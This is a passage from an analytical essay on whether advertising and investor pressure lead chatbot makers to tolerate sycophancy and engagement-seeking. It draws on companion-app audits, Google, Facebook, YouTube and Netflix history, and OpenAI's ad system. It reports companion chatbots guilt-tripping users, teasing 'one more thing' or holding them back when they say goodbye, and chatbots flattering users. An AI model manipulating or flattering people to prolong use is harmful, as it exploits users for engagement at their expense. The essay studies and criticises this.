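This explanation is weak for 2024 and stronger for late 2025. When OpenAI first trained GPT-4o on users' preferences in 2024, Altman was still calling ads a last resort. Turley's memo came in October 2025, less than four months before the ads began. Expected ad revenue may have been one reason to want 5% more daily users, although no published part of the memo mentions it.

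Investors were probably a larger source of pressure in 2025. They had valued OpenAI at $500 billion when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, or about $625 per user. Ads earned only about $1 per user per year even in August 2026. The valuation also reflected OpenAI's research and business sales, so one more user would not have added $625. But the company had signed computing deals worth up to $1.4 trillion and might not have been able to pay for them if growth slowed.

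Subscriptions added to the engagement pressure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes the rate at which subscribers leave as a continuing challenge. OpenAI had also missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

OpenAI before February 2026 is therefore a poor example of a company without advertising incentives. It had at least three reasons to want more use, and the record does not show how much each contributed. Pressure from investors could make the effect of ads hard to notice for some years. But investors fund growth because they expect it to produce revenue, and a company that can no longer rely on them must fund itself from the revenue its users generate. The difference between ads and subscriptions would then matter more than it did in 2025.

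### Companion apps and the goodbye

Companion apps let people chat with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. Many earn most of their money from subscriptions and in-app purchases, so they are another test of what happens without much advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what six popular apps do when a user says goodbye.

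The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app, and two people judged whether each reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative. Some companions tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss. A few described physically holding the user back.

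| App | Manipulative replies | Ads at the time | Paid extras at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

Replika and Character.ai earned nothing from ads but still pressured departing users to stay. They did so 29% of the time on average, compared with 43% for the three apps with ads. But Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five commercial companions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of advertising. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, is evidence that a companion can let people leave politely.

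The apps with ads don't depend on ads alone. KrASIA's *Talkie’s global traction puts MiniMax in AI’s top tier, but risks loom* reports that Talkie earns considerable ad revenue but relies mainly on subscriptions and in-app purchases. Users can pay for extra features, including random draws through a gacha system. MiniMax, Talkie's developer, lists online marketing among its revenue sources, alongside subscriptions and in-app token purchases.

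Unlike flat subscriptions, in-app purchases give a company more chances to earn money the longer someone chats. The user might buy another feature or another draw, much as they might see another ad. An app without ads can therefore have the same reason as an ad-funded one to lengthen conversations.

The audit doesn't establish that any company designed these replies. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and some may have written clingy ones. A language model can also learn guilt-inducing goodbyes from the fiction and conversations in its training data. The audit covered each app only once, so it can't show whether the behavior developed after release. But a provider could find such replies as easily as the researchers did.

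De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either an ordinary reply or a manipulative one. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

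| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time | Intention to quit, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Begging the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

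The hint had by far the largest effect. De Freitas and colleagues describe engagement increasing by up to 14 times, but it started close to zero, and the gain was about three messages and 82 seconds. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

The extra use came without a matching gain for users. People who received the hint stayed out of curiosity, and they didn't expect to enjoy the conversation more than people who got an ordinary farewell did. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued past the goodbye, drawn from across the five manipulative replies. In about three quarters, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

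The harsher replies made people want to quit, so any provider has a reason to remove them. The hint didn't have that effect, so providers have little market incentive to correct it. It resembles the teaser-style phrasing that OpenAI later reduced in GPT-5.3 Instant.

The value of that hint depends on how the provider earns its money. At the serving cost assumed in the worked example, the extra messages after one goodbye would cost a subscription provider about 0.7 cents and bring in nothing. An advertising provider would earn about 12 cents from them, assuming ad revenue of $100 billion a year. A subscription provider would have a reason to use such hooks only if it believed they also kept people subscribed, and the experiment gives no reason to believe that. But the participants were paid and had no history with the chatbot, so the result may not hold for someone who has talked to the same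 companion for a year.

### Business customers

Business customers should give a provider the clearest reason to correct flattery. A company that uses a chatbot to write software loses money if the chatbot praises a faulty design. But the evidence that businesses demand less agreeable models is indirect.

The training that made early versions of GPT-4o popular with ordinary users hardly improved the model's science or reasoning, so it gave businesses little extra to pay for. OpenAI's reasoning models, which take longer to work through a problem, were good at some demanding work but slower or less helpful for everyday tasks such as drafting an email. A provider that wants more business revenue therefore has reason to put more effort into abilities that don't depend on pleasing the user.

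OpenAI's priorities changed in this direction when it pursued business customers in 2026. DT Next's *High-wire act* reports that Fidji Simo, who led the company's products, told employees, "We really have to nail productivity". OpenAI put more resources into Codex, its coding product for businesses. Simo also called the situation a code red, but she was concerned about the quality of work tools, while Turley's memo had set a target for daily users. OpenAI was building ad products in ChatGPT at the same time, so it was responding to both incentives.

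Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. By late 2025 it had moved slightly ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients, and it had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. But that was the year before it released Claude, so demand from Claude's business customers can't have been the reason for the test. Its models also favored the user's side in Conlon and Schwardmann's tests, as every other company's did. Business revenue evidently doesn't remove sycophancy, even if it makes a provider more willing to reduce it.

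Business customers can even delay a correction. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists an exception for business, enterprise and education customers, who could use GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) until April 3, 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI removed it from ordinary chats. These customers probably needed time to adapt their tools, and their employees may not have cared about the model's warmth. OpenAI also left the model available to outside developers when it announced the retirement.

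What a business customer wants depends on what it sells. Around 2020, Replika was an OpenAI customer that used the company's language model to run artificial friends, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance about eating disorders and suicide. Some OpenAI employees thought letting Replika use the model was too risky, while others argued that adults should decide for themselves.

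The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". By late 2025, OpenAI was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT. Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, but OpenAI now also had its own consumer product to grow.

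## What advertising-funded media did when engagement and quality conflicted

ChatGPT has carried ads for only ten months, but newspapers, search engines and social media have depended on advertising for much longer. Google, YouTube and Facebook have all faced decisions in which serving users better seemed likely to reduce use. In several cases they delayed the better option or adopted a weaker version. In others they accepted a drop in use, and use sometimes recovered later. This history partly supports the claim that advertising slows correction, but these products cost far less to run than a chatbot.

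### Selling attention

The idea of an attention economy goes back to a 1971 essay by the economist Herbert Simon, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. Simon argued that information uses up its recipients' attention, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. A company that attracts attention can then sell it.

Tim Wu's history *The Attention Merchants* (2016) traces advertising-funded media to the New York Sun, which Benjamin Day founded in 1833. Day sold the paper for a penny when most others cost six cents, and made his profit from advertisers. He needed as many readers as possible, and in 1835 the Sun ran a series of invented reports about winged creatures living on the moon.

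But advertising also made some newspapers better. In *Newspapers and Parties* (2011), Maria Petrova studied American newspapers of the 1880s, when many depended on political parties for money. Newspapers were more likely to be independent of parties in places where advertising was more profitable. Those places might have differed in other ways, so Petrova also used local restrictions on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution, which affected newspapers' ad revenue, and found a similar result.

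Petrova's finding illustrates that the effect of advertising depends on what funding it replaces. The alternative for a newspaper in 1880 was often a party that wanted favorable coverage, while for a chatbot it is usually subscribers, businesses or investors. Independence from parties is also a different kind of quality from restraint in seeking readers, and the Sun had only the first when it published the moon stories.

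### Google Search

In 1998, before Google sold any ads, its founders Brin and Page argued in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that the goals of advertising don't always match those of good search. One of the top results for "cellular phone" in their prototype was a study of how phones distract drivers. A search engine that took money from phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to them. Brin and Page also noted that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want.

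The first point concerns answers slanted toward sponsors. The second is closer to engagement drift, because it means a company can lose money by helping people too efficiently.

Google's managers argued in 2019 about a conflict between engagement and quality. On February 5 the ads team declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was behind forecast. In their emails, Fisher and Dischler listed weak growth in searches as one of three causes.

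In emails that the US Justice Department released in its antitrust case against Google, Gomes, Fox and Thakur (2023) discussed whether the search team could promise the 2% increase in commercial searches that the company wanted that year. Commercial searches are those by people who might buy something. Shashi Thakur compared search to a shopping mall. Google wanted people to return often but also to find things quickly, which could mean that they looked at fewer products per visit. He concluded that his team couldn't fine-tune the number of searches without abandoning its work on efficiency. Nick Fox explained the ads team's complaint by comparing Google to a factory. The ads team set the price of each item and thought the search team was doing too little to increase the quantity.

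Ben Gomes, then head of search, worried that his team was "getting too close to the money". A few months earlier, Gomes (2023) had written that growth should come from benefits to users, so that tactics like excessive notifications didn't hurt the company in the long term.

The emergency lasted seven weeks, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). In a draft reply to Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of advertising, Gomes wrote that Google could easily get more searches by turning off spelling correction. He later testified that it would never have done so. The two men agreed to stop using the number of searches as a metric and to count groups of searches instead. Under such a measure, needing one search rather than four no longer counts as a loss. A chatbot provider could similarly count finished tasks instead of messages.

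This part of the episode counts against the argument, because an advertising-funded company recognized a bad measure and replaced it. But about a year later Gomes left his post, and Raghavan eventually ran both search and advertising. Google says its ads don't affect its ordinary search results.

A second dispute that spring was over a proposal to undo a change to the address bar of Google's Chrome browser. Google had made the change about seven months earlier, and it had reduced searches. Dischler (2023) and other executives discussed the proposal in emails.

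- **What they knew.** Anil Sabharwal, who represented the Chrome team, wrote that everyone agreed that undoing the change would be worse for users. When Google removed it for some people as a test, users noticed and called it a bug.
- **What it cost.** Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, warned that Google was about to miss its revenue plan for a second quarter in a row. He asked, "how badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?"
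- **What they decided.** They postponed the decision. Sabharwal's team found other ways to increase searches, such as better suggestions in the address bar, and the group planned to reconsider two weeks later. The exchange ends on May 3 without a final decision.

Sabharwal also wrote that, in hindsight, his team would probably have delayed the change until other launches could make up for the lost searches. Users would then have waited for an improvement because it reduced opportunities to show ads. The executives were weighing quality against ad revenue, as they would in deciding whether to correct drift, although undoing an improvement is not quite the same as leaving drift in place. Executives at a subscription-funded search engine would have had no comparable reason to count the lost searches, though they might have made similar arguments about lost subscribers.

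Google found in a 2020 study that it would not lose search revenue if it significantly reduced the quality of its search engine, according to Judge Amit Mehta's 2024 opinion in *United States v. Google*. Mehta treated this as evidence of monopoly power, since a company with strong competitors would expect to lose users if its product got worse.

Mehta called Google's search engine the best in the industry, and his opinion doesn't show that Google made search worse to earn more. The study is evidence about what happens when users have no real alternative. ChatGPT has closer competitors than Google had in 2020, and a person can ask Claude or Gemini the same question in seconds. That protection against declining quality would weaken if one chatbot became dominant, or if years of stored memories made it hard to switch.

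### YouTube

YouTube, which belongs to Google and earns most of its money from ads, once recommended videos largely by how many people clicked on them, which rewarded misleading titles and images. In 2012 it began to favor watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change because it believed viewers would get more value.

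YouTube accepted a large fall in views to correct something that annoyed its users, even though fewer views meant fewer chances to show an ad at the start of a video. But it replaced views with another measure of engagement and set itself a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016.

Ranking by watch time favors any video that holds people's attention, including one about a conspiracy theory. Mark Bergen reported for Bloomberg in 2019 that employees had raised this problem at YouTube and that executives had turned down their proposals. Yonatan Zunger, a Google engineer, had suggested around 2016 that videos close to breaking YouTube's rules stay on the site but not appear in recommendations.

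YouTube adopted a similar policy in January 2019, saying it would recommend less "borderline" content, such as videos promoting fake cures for serious illnesses or claiming the earth is flat. By December, Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to.

YouTube made the correction two or three years after Zunger's proposal, but it is unclear how much viewing it would have lost by acting sooner. Borderline content made up less than 1% of the site's content. Goodrow reported that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If executives had expected that, advertising would have given them no reason to wait. They may have feared a drop in viewing that did not happen, or been reluctant to restrict legal speech. YouTube also needed people to judge videos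 and software to apply those judgments at scale.

### Facebook's feed

Facebook is the clearest case of an advertising-funded company choosing to accept less use of its product. In late 2017 it began showing fewer viral videos. Meta (2018) reported that its changes had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. According to WGBH (2018), that was roughly 5% of the total, and the number of daily users still rose slightly to 1.4 billion. The average user spent about two minutes less on Facebook each day.

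Facebook's revenue didn't suffer. Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* reports that the average price of an ad rose by 43% in the same quarter. Revenue depends on ad prices as well as the time users spend, so a company whose prices are rising rapidly can lose some of that time without losing revenue. Google's executives considered undoing an improvement when revenue was behind plan. OpenAI in late 2026 resembles Facebook in that its ad revenue is rising quickly, and Google in that its total revenue is behind its projections.

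In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts to give more weight to "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and shares between friends. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site. According to internal documents described by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz in The Wall Street Journal in 2021, Facebook also made the change because comments and other interactions had been declining. Under the new system a like was worth one point and a substantial comment was worth 30.

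Angry posts attract many comments, and Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were making their posts more sensational. Part of the problem was that Facebook boosted posts it predicted would be shared through long chains of people. Facebook had already removed this boost for posts about politics and health, and in 2020 a team proposed removing it more widely. According to an internal summary, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions.

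By this time Facebook knew about the problem, had tested a remedy and had set a limit on how much engagement it would give up. More than a year later, it began giving comments and shares less weight when ranking political posts. Facebook said in its defense that people will exploit any ranking system and that it had a team to deal with this abuse.

### A weaker fix

Another Facebook experiment in 2020 involved a choice like the one a chatbot provider would face over flattery. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the experiment, based on an internal summary. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad.

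The team then trained software to predict which posts people would call bad for the world, and moved those posts lower in the feed. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. The internal summary called the results good except for this fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved it.

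Facebook thus corrected the problem only in part, as a company might if small corrections barely reduced use and thorough ones reduced it more. Facebook's spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. But according to the summary, Facebook tried something weaker because sessions fell. A subscription company that feared cancellations might also have objected to that fall.

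Facebook also rejected fixes for reasons that had little to do with advertising. One proposed tool would have told users when they had interacted with false news and sent them to a fact-check. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that policy executives vetoed it because it would mostly have notified people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, disputed this and said the tool hadn't worked as well as hoped.

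After the November 2020 election, Facebook also gave more prominence to publishers with high scores for the quality of their journalism. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but Rosen said the company had always meant it to be temporary. It was unclear how keeping it would have affected time on the site, so the decision is weak evidence either way.

### Notifications and the length of a test

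Companies may also tolerate drift because they measure its effects too soon. Meta's analytics team tested sending Facebook users only a few notifications. At first, this seemed to increase users' satisfaction but reduce their use of the site, but the team continued the experiment for a year. The blogger exde601e (2023), in *Analytics at Meta*, quotes the team's finding that use gradually recovered and that, after a year, people who got fewer notifications used Facebook more.

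Instagram, which Meta also owns, similarly sent far fewer notifications without a fall in engagement. It used to choose notifications by how likely people were to click on them. Meta (2022) explains that some people would have opened the app anyway, so Instagram switched to sending the notifications most likely to change what a person did.

If flattery works like notifications, a chatbot provider could correct it and gain users within a year, so an advertising-funded provider would have as much reason to correct it as any other. But the provider would have to wait for the result, and Dischler's emails show how hard that can be when a company wants more searches before the end of the quarter. People can also tire of interruptions more easily than of being told they are right. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the supportive chatbot's advantage in making people feel understood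 grew over time.

### Time goals and teenage users

Lawsuits over social media and children have made more of Meta's internal documents public. In February 2026, Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded her $6 million (Fortune, 2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

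Meta set goals for how much time users spent on its platforms. *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026) describes Zuckerberg's deposition in a New Mexico case, where he called time spent "one of the major engagement goals" but said the company had focused on other measures since about 2017. Briefly's *Zuckerberg testifies in landmark social media addiction trial* cites a 2015 email in which he wanted to increase time spent by 12% the next year. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports internal goals to increase the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, although the minimum age is 13.

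Whether such goals continued is in dispute. A 2022 document projected that average daily time on Instagram would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, and called these figures "milestones" (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, *Takeaways*). Zuckerberg testified that they were expectations rather than goals. Education Week (2026) quotes his underlying view that "if something is valuable, people will use it more". That is often true, but a company that never measured the benefit separately would believe it too.

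Time goals mainly show that a company seeks engagement, while a dispute over teenagers' privacy is better evidence of whether it corrects a known problem. On a private Instagram account, only approved followers can see what someone posts, which makes it harder for strangers to find and contact a child. According to Senator Schatz's office, a court filing alleges that Meta considered making all teenagers' accounts private in 2019 but decided against it after finding that this would "likely smash engagement". The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, reports from the same litigation that by 2020 Meta's growth team expected private accounts to reduce Instagram's monthly teenage users by 1.5 million a year.

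Meta then made the change in stages. According to its *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta announced in 2021 that new Instagram users under 16 in the United States would get private accounts by default, while existing users that age would get a notification encouraging them to switch. Meta began placing teenagers in private accounts automatically in September 2024, five years after the alleged decision.

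A Meta spokesperson told Scripps News that the allegations rely on "cherry-picked quotes". The plaintiffs did choose these documents to support their case, and the documents may leave out other reasons for the delay. But if the estimate is genuine, this case is the closest historical match to the claim about advertising. The company knew of a risk, had a simple remedy and had estimated how many users it would lose by applying it, but took years to apply it fully.

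It is less certain that advertising caused the delay. Zuckerberg testified that teenagers produce less than 1% of Instagram's revenue because most have little money to spend. Meta probably valued them as future adult users. A subscription company might also want to attract future customers while they are young.

### What people do when harmful posts disappear

Independent experiments can show whether people would use a company's platform less if it removed harmful content. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* reports a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who also built an economic model predicting that an ad-funded platform can profit from harmful content. Several hundred people installed a browser extension, which hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them for six weeks.

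People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. Their own posts also became less toxic. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found evidence that toxic content draws people in by making them curious, and that people don't always benefit more from more engaging content. Curiosity also kept people chatting in the experiment on companion apps.

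Other experiments had similar results. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Those users saw much less political news from untrustworthy sources, but they also clicked and reacted less, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment on another platform, people shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts altogether.

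These results conflict with YouTube's report that demoting tabloid-style videos increased watch time. The length of the tests may partly explain the difference, since six weeks may be too short for people to notice that a service has improved and return to it more often. Companies also have reason to publish results in which improving quality didn't reduce engagement, while critics and plaintiffs look for documents showing that a company chose growth over quality. The field experiment has neither bias, and it found a trade-off between quality and engagement, though only among volunteers with a browser extension.

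The experiments establish that a correction can reduce how much people use an advertising-funded platform, but they don't show what a company will do about that loss. At Facebook and Google, executives sometimes treated such losses as a reason to hold back on corrections.

### Netflix without ads

A fair test of advertising's effect also requires a company that didn't depend on it. Netflix funded its streaming service through subscriptions alone until November 2022, when it introduced a cheaper plan with ads. Well before that, it was trying to increase the hours people watched. In 2017 its chief executive, Reed Hastings, told investors that Netflix competed with sleep.

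Netflix wanted people to watch more because that helped it keep subscribers. Two of its executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that improvements in viewing time and retention were strongly correlated. The company used both to judge A/B tests. It also started the next episode automatically, which made it easier to keep watching than to stop.

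Netflix, which had no advertisers at the time, could also be slow to fix an annoyance. For years, subscribers complained that previews began playing, with sound, when they paused on a title while browsing. Netflix knew of the complaints well before February 2020, when it added a simple remedy, a setting to turn the previews off. The previews may have increased engagement, but they may also have helped people choose, and Netflix hasn't published how the setting affected viewing time.

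Most of Netflix's costs come from making or licensing shows and don't depend on how many hours people watch. Sending a subscriber one more episode costs little, so Netflix can encourage more viewing to reduce cancellations without spending much more. A chatbot provider with flat subscriptions has more reason to find other ways to keep subscribers, because extra use costs it more than it costs Netflix.

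### Whether search or social media is the better model

Critics have likened OpenAI to Facebook, but ChatGPT also has much in common with Google Search. The choice of comparison matters because Facebook and Google Search make money in different ways.

| | Search engine | Social media feed | Chatbot with ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people come | To find something | Mostly for leisure and company | For tasks, advice and company |
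| What makes an ad valuable | The user wants to buy something now | The platform knows the user's interests | The conversation reveals what the user wants |
| Cost of one more use | Very low | Very low | Possibly as much as the ad revenue it brings in |
| Who produces the harmful content | Mostly other websites | Mostly other users | The provider's own model |
| When users notice poor quality | Often at once | Often never | Soon for many tasks, perhaps never for personal advice |

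The largest difference for ChatGPT is the cost of serving users. When Facebook gave up 50 million hours of use a day, it saved little on computing compared with what it earned from advertisers, but ChatGPT's ads may only just have covered the cost of answering messages in late 2026. Ortutay reports that Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025, almost all of it from ads. That is about $57 a year for each of its roughly 3.5 billion daily users, compared with about $2.50 for each weekly ChatGPT user at the rate reached after Cyber Monday. Executives at Facebook and Google therefore had far more revenue at stake per user than OpenAI's do now. In the scenario where ChatGPT earns $100 billion a year from ads, its revenue per user would be close to Meta's.

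ChatGPT also resembles search in relying on ads that people click, which gives OpenAI less reason to prolong personal conversations. But Google's emails show that showing ads to people who intend to buy doesn't remove the pressure to increase use. Google wanted more commercial searches, and its executives considered making Chrome worse for everyone to get them.

Social media is probably the better guide to how advertising-funded chatbots would handle personal advice, since people may never notice poor quality in their feeds or in a chatbot's advice. Facebook's survey about posts that were bad for the world at least let users identify a problem. A similar survey of chatbot users could miss flattery, because people often think a chatbot that agrees with them is objective.

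Chatbot providers also have fewer excuses for leaving a problem alone. Facebook and YouTube distribute what other people say, so a fix can restrict someone's speech or favor one side in politics, and these concerns probably caused some of their delays. A chatbot's answers come from the provider's own model, so making them less flattering doesn't silence anyone. But the technical problem is harder. Facebook can move a post down the feed without changing the rest, while retraining a model to flatter less may also make it colder or less useful.

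The low ad revenue from personal conversations is not much reassurance either. Teenagers brought Instagram almost no revenue, yet Meta took years to make all their accounts private. A 2024 document quoted by the Tech Oversight Project called gaining new teenage users "mission critical". OpenAI may likewise value free users for what it could earn from them later.

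## Promises and other pressures against tolerating drift

OpenAI has promised not to optimize ChatGPT for time spent, and it uses separate systems to choose ads and write answers. It also faces pressure from users who could leave, cautious advertisers, business customers, journalists and courts. The fifth premise is that such promises and pressures do not cancel the extra incentive to tolerate drift. At late-2026 ad rates they may well cancel it, because extra messages from free users earn almost nothing. But most of these pressures respond to problems people can see, so they would do less to restrain subtle flattery at a provider that earned much more from ads.

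### The pledge on time spent

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the January announcement by Fidji Simo, contains five principles.

- **Mission alignment.** Ads serve OpenAI's mission and make AI more accessible.
- **Answer independence.** Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI optimizes for what is most helpful to the user.
- **Conversation privacy.** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
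- **Choice and control.** Users can turn off personalized ads, and OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan.
- **Long-term value.** "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

Only the last principle bears directly on engagement drift, and time spent is just one measure of engagement.

| Measure | Drift that could raise it | Does the pledge's wording cover it? |
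|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use | Needless follow-up questions | Yes |
| Messages sent | Needless follow-up questions | Not explicitly |
| Days of use | Flattery and emotional attachment | No |
| Thumbs-up ratings | Flattery and agreement | No |

OpenAI had made a similar statement in August 2025, before it planned to show ads. In a post about what it optimizes ChatGPT for, it wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It said it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Two months later, Turley's memo set the goal of 5% more daily users. That goal was compatible with the pledge, because the number of daily users doesn't depend on how long each person spends on ChatGPT.

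Return visits are a better measure than minutes in one respect, because a chatbot can't raise them simply by being slow or long-winded, but flattery can still raise them. In the worked example with $100 billion in annual ad revenue, retention also added more than extra messages did, so the pledge leaves out the larger part of the incentive.

A pledge about what OpenAI optimizes for also doesn't cover how it will handle unintended drift. Suppose training on users' ratings makes ChatGPT too agreeable, and a corrected version reduces daily use. OpenAI could postpone the correction without ever optimizing for time spent. It could address this problem by promising not to delay or weaken a correction because it would reduce use. Outsiders could check that promise if OpenAI published when it found each problem, when it fixed it, and how use changed.

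OpenAI has also ranked its priorities for ads more fully, putting users' trust first, then value to users, then advertisers and finally revenue. This ranking should stop the company from letting sponsors buy favorable answers. It may not stop flattery, because people often trust a flattering chatbot more, as Cheng and colleagues found. A company that measured trust by asking users could therefore mistake drift for an improvement.

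The pledge has become less prominent since January. When the test began in February, OpenAI restated its principles but left out the sentence on time spent. It named three things that would always remain true: independent answers, private conversations and users' control over their experience. The sentence is also missing from the August announcement that ads had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, in which OpenAI called protecting trust its "North Star". These omissions don't withdraw the pledge, and both announcements refer to the original principles. But OpenAI has repeated its promise about sponsored answers far more often than its promise about engagement.

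### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI supports the promise of answer independence with its software design, which it described in October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes the steps.

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
2. It searches an index for ads whose numbers are close to those of the conversation.
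3. A language model trained for this job interprets the chat and nominates candidates. It doesn't decide which ad wins or what the advertiser pays.
4. Separate checks assess whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and budget, enforce OpenAI's policies and remove duplicates.
5. An auction settles the placement and the price.
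6. A last check can block an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.
7. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

OpenAI calls its ad auction a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the standard form, each bid is multiplied by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. If one advertiser bids $5 a click with a score of 0.4 and another bids $3 with a score of 0.8, their totals are 2.0 and 2.4. The second advertiser wins and pays $2.50 a click, since 2.50 × 0.8 = 2.0. A rich advertiser therefore can't easily buy its way into unrelated conversations, though outsiders have found that some ads are still unrelated.

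ChatGPT's ad system receives information from the conversation but doesn't send instructions back to the model that answers. The ad system and the chatbot have separate code and models, so ChatGPT can answer even when the ad system fails. OpenAI's Asad Awan told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

Running ads on software separate from the chatbot is good protection against sponsored answers, because an advertiser has no way to ask ChatGPT to praise its mattress. The separation can't by itself stop a company from training its chatbot on ad-click data, but doing so would break the promise that ads don't influence answers.

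Engagement drift can raise ad revenue even if neither advertisers nor ad software influence the model. Suppose an update makes ChatGPT praise people's plans more, and they start coming back more often. There are then more conversations in which to show ads, so revenue rises. When somebody proposes a correction, executives can estimate the lost ad revenue just as easily as if one system both wrote the answers and placed the ads. Google had separate teams for search and ads in 2019, and they still argued over the number of searches.

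OpenAI has also begun testing a kind of ad to which the promise may not apply. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, introduces Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an ad can talk to an agent sponsored by the business. ChatGPT's own answers can stay independent while the user talks to the sponsored agent. That agent could flatter a shopper into a purchase, and the business would have little reason to object.

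### Users who can leave

In one respect, advertising strengthens the pressure on chatbot companies to behave well, because it gives users a new reason to switch, and switching is easy. A user who would otherwise have believed a compliment may become suspicious when an ad appears beneath it. Perplexity gave up ads over such worries, and Claude is a well-known alternative without them.

But a provider loses less revenue when a free user leaves than when a subscriber does, at least at the ad rates of late 2026. Free users also have no monthly charge to prompt them to reconsider whether the chatbot is worth having.

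The threat that users will leave protects them only from faults they notice, and they often don't notice one-sided advice. Competition would restrain flattery better if more people asked two chatbots the same question.

### Advertisers and distressing conversations

Advertisers don't want their products to appear beside a conversation about suicide or a conspiracy theory. This pressure exists only because of the ads, and it has produced detailed rules. The November 20 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) excludes ads from two broad groups of conversations. One covers topics that could embarrass a brand, such as hate, terrorism and fabricated claims presented as true. The other covers vulnerable users, including people who are grieving, lonely or in distress over a relationship.

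The second group also includes "unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT", for example when someone becomes exclusively attached to it or uses it in place of human support. If OpenAI's system recognizes these conversations, they bring in no ad revenue but still cost money to serve. Very heavy users like those whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied could be profitable in the $100 billion scenario, but not while their conversations were excluded from ads. During that time, a provider would save money by interrupting their long chats.

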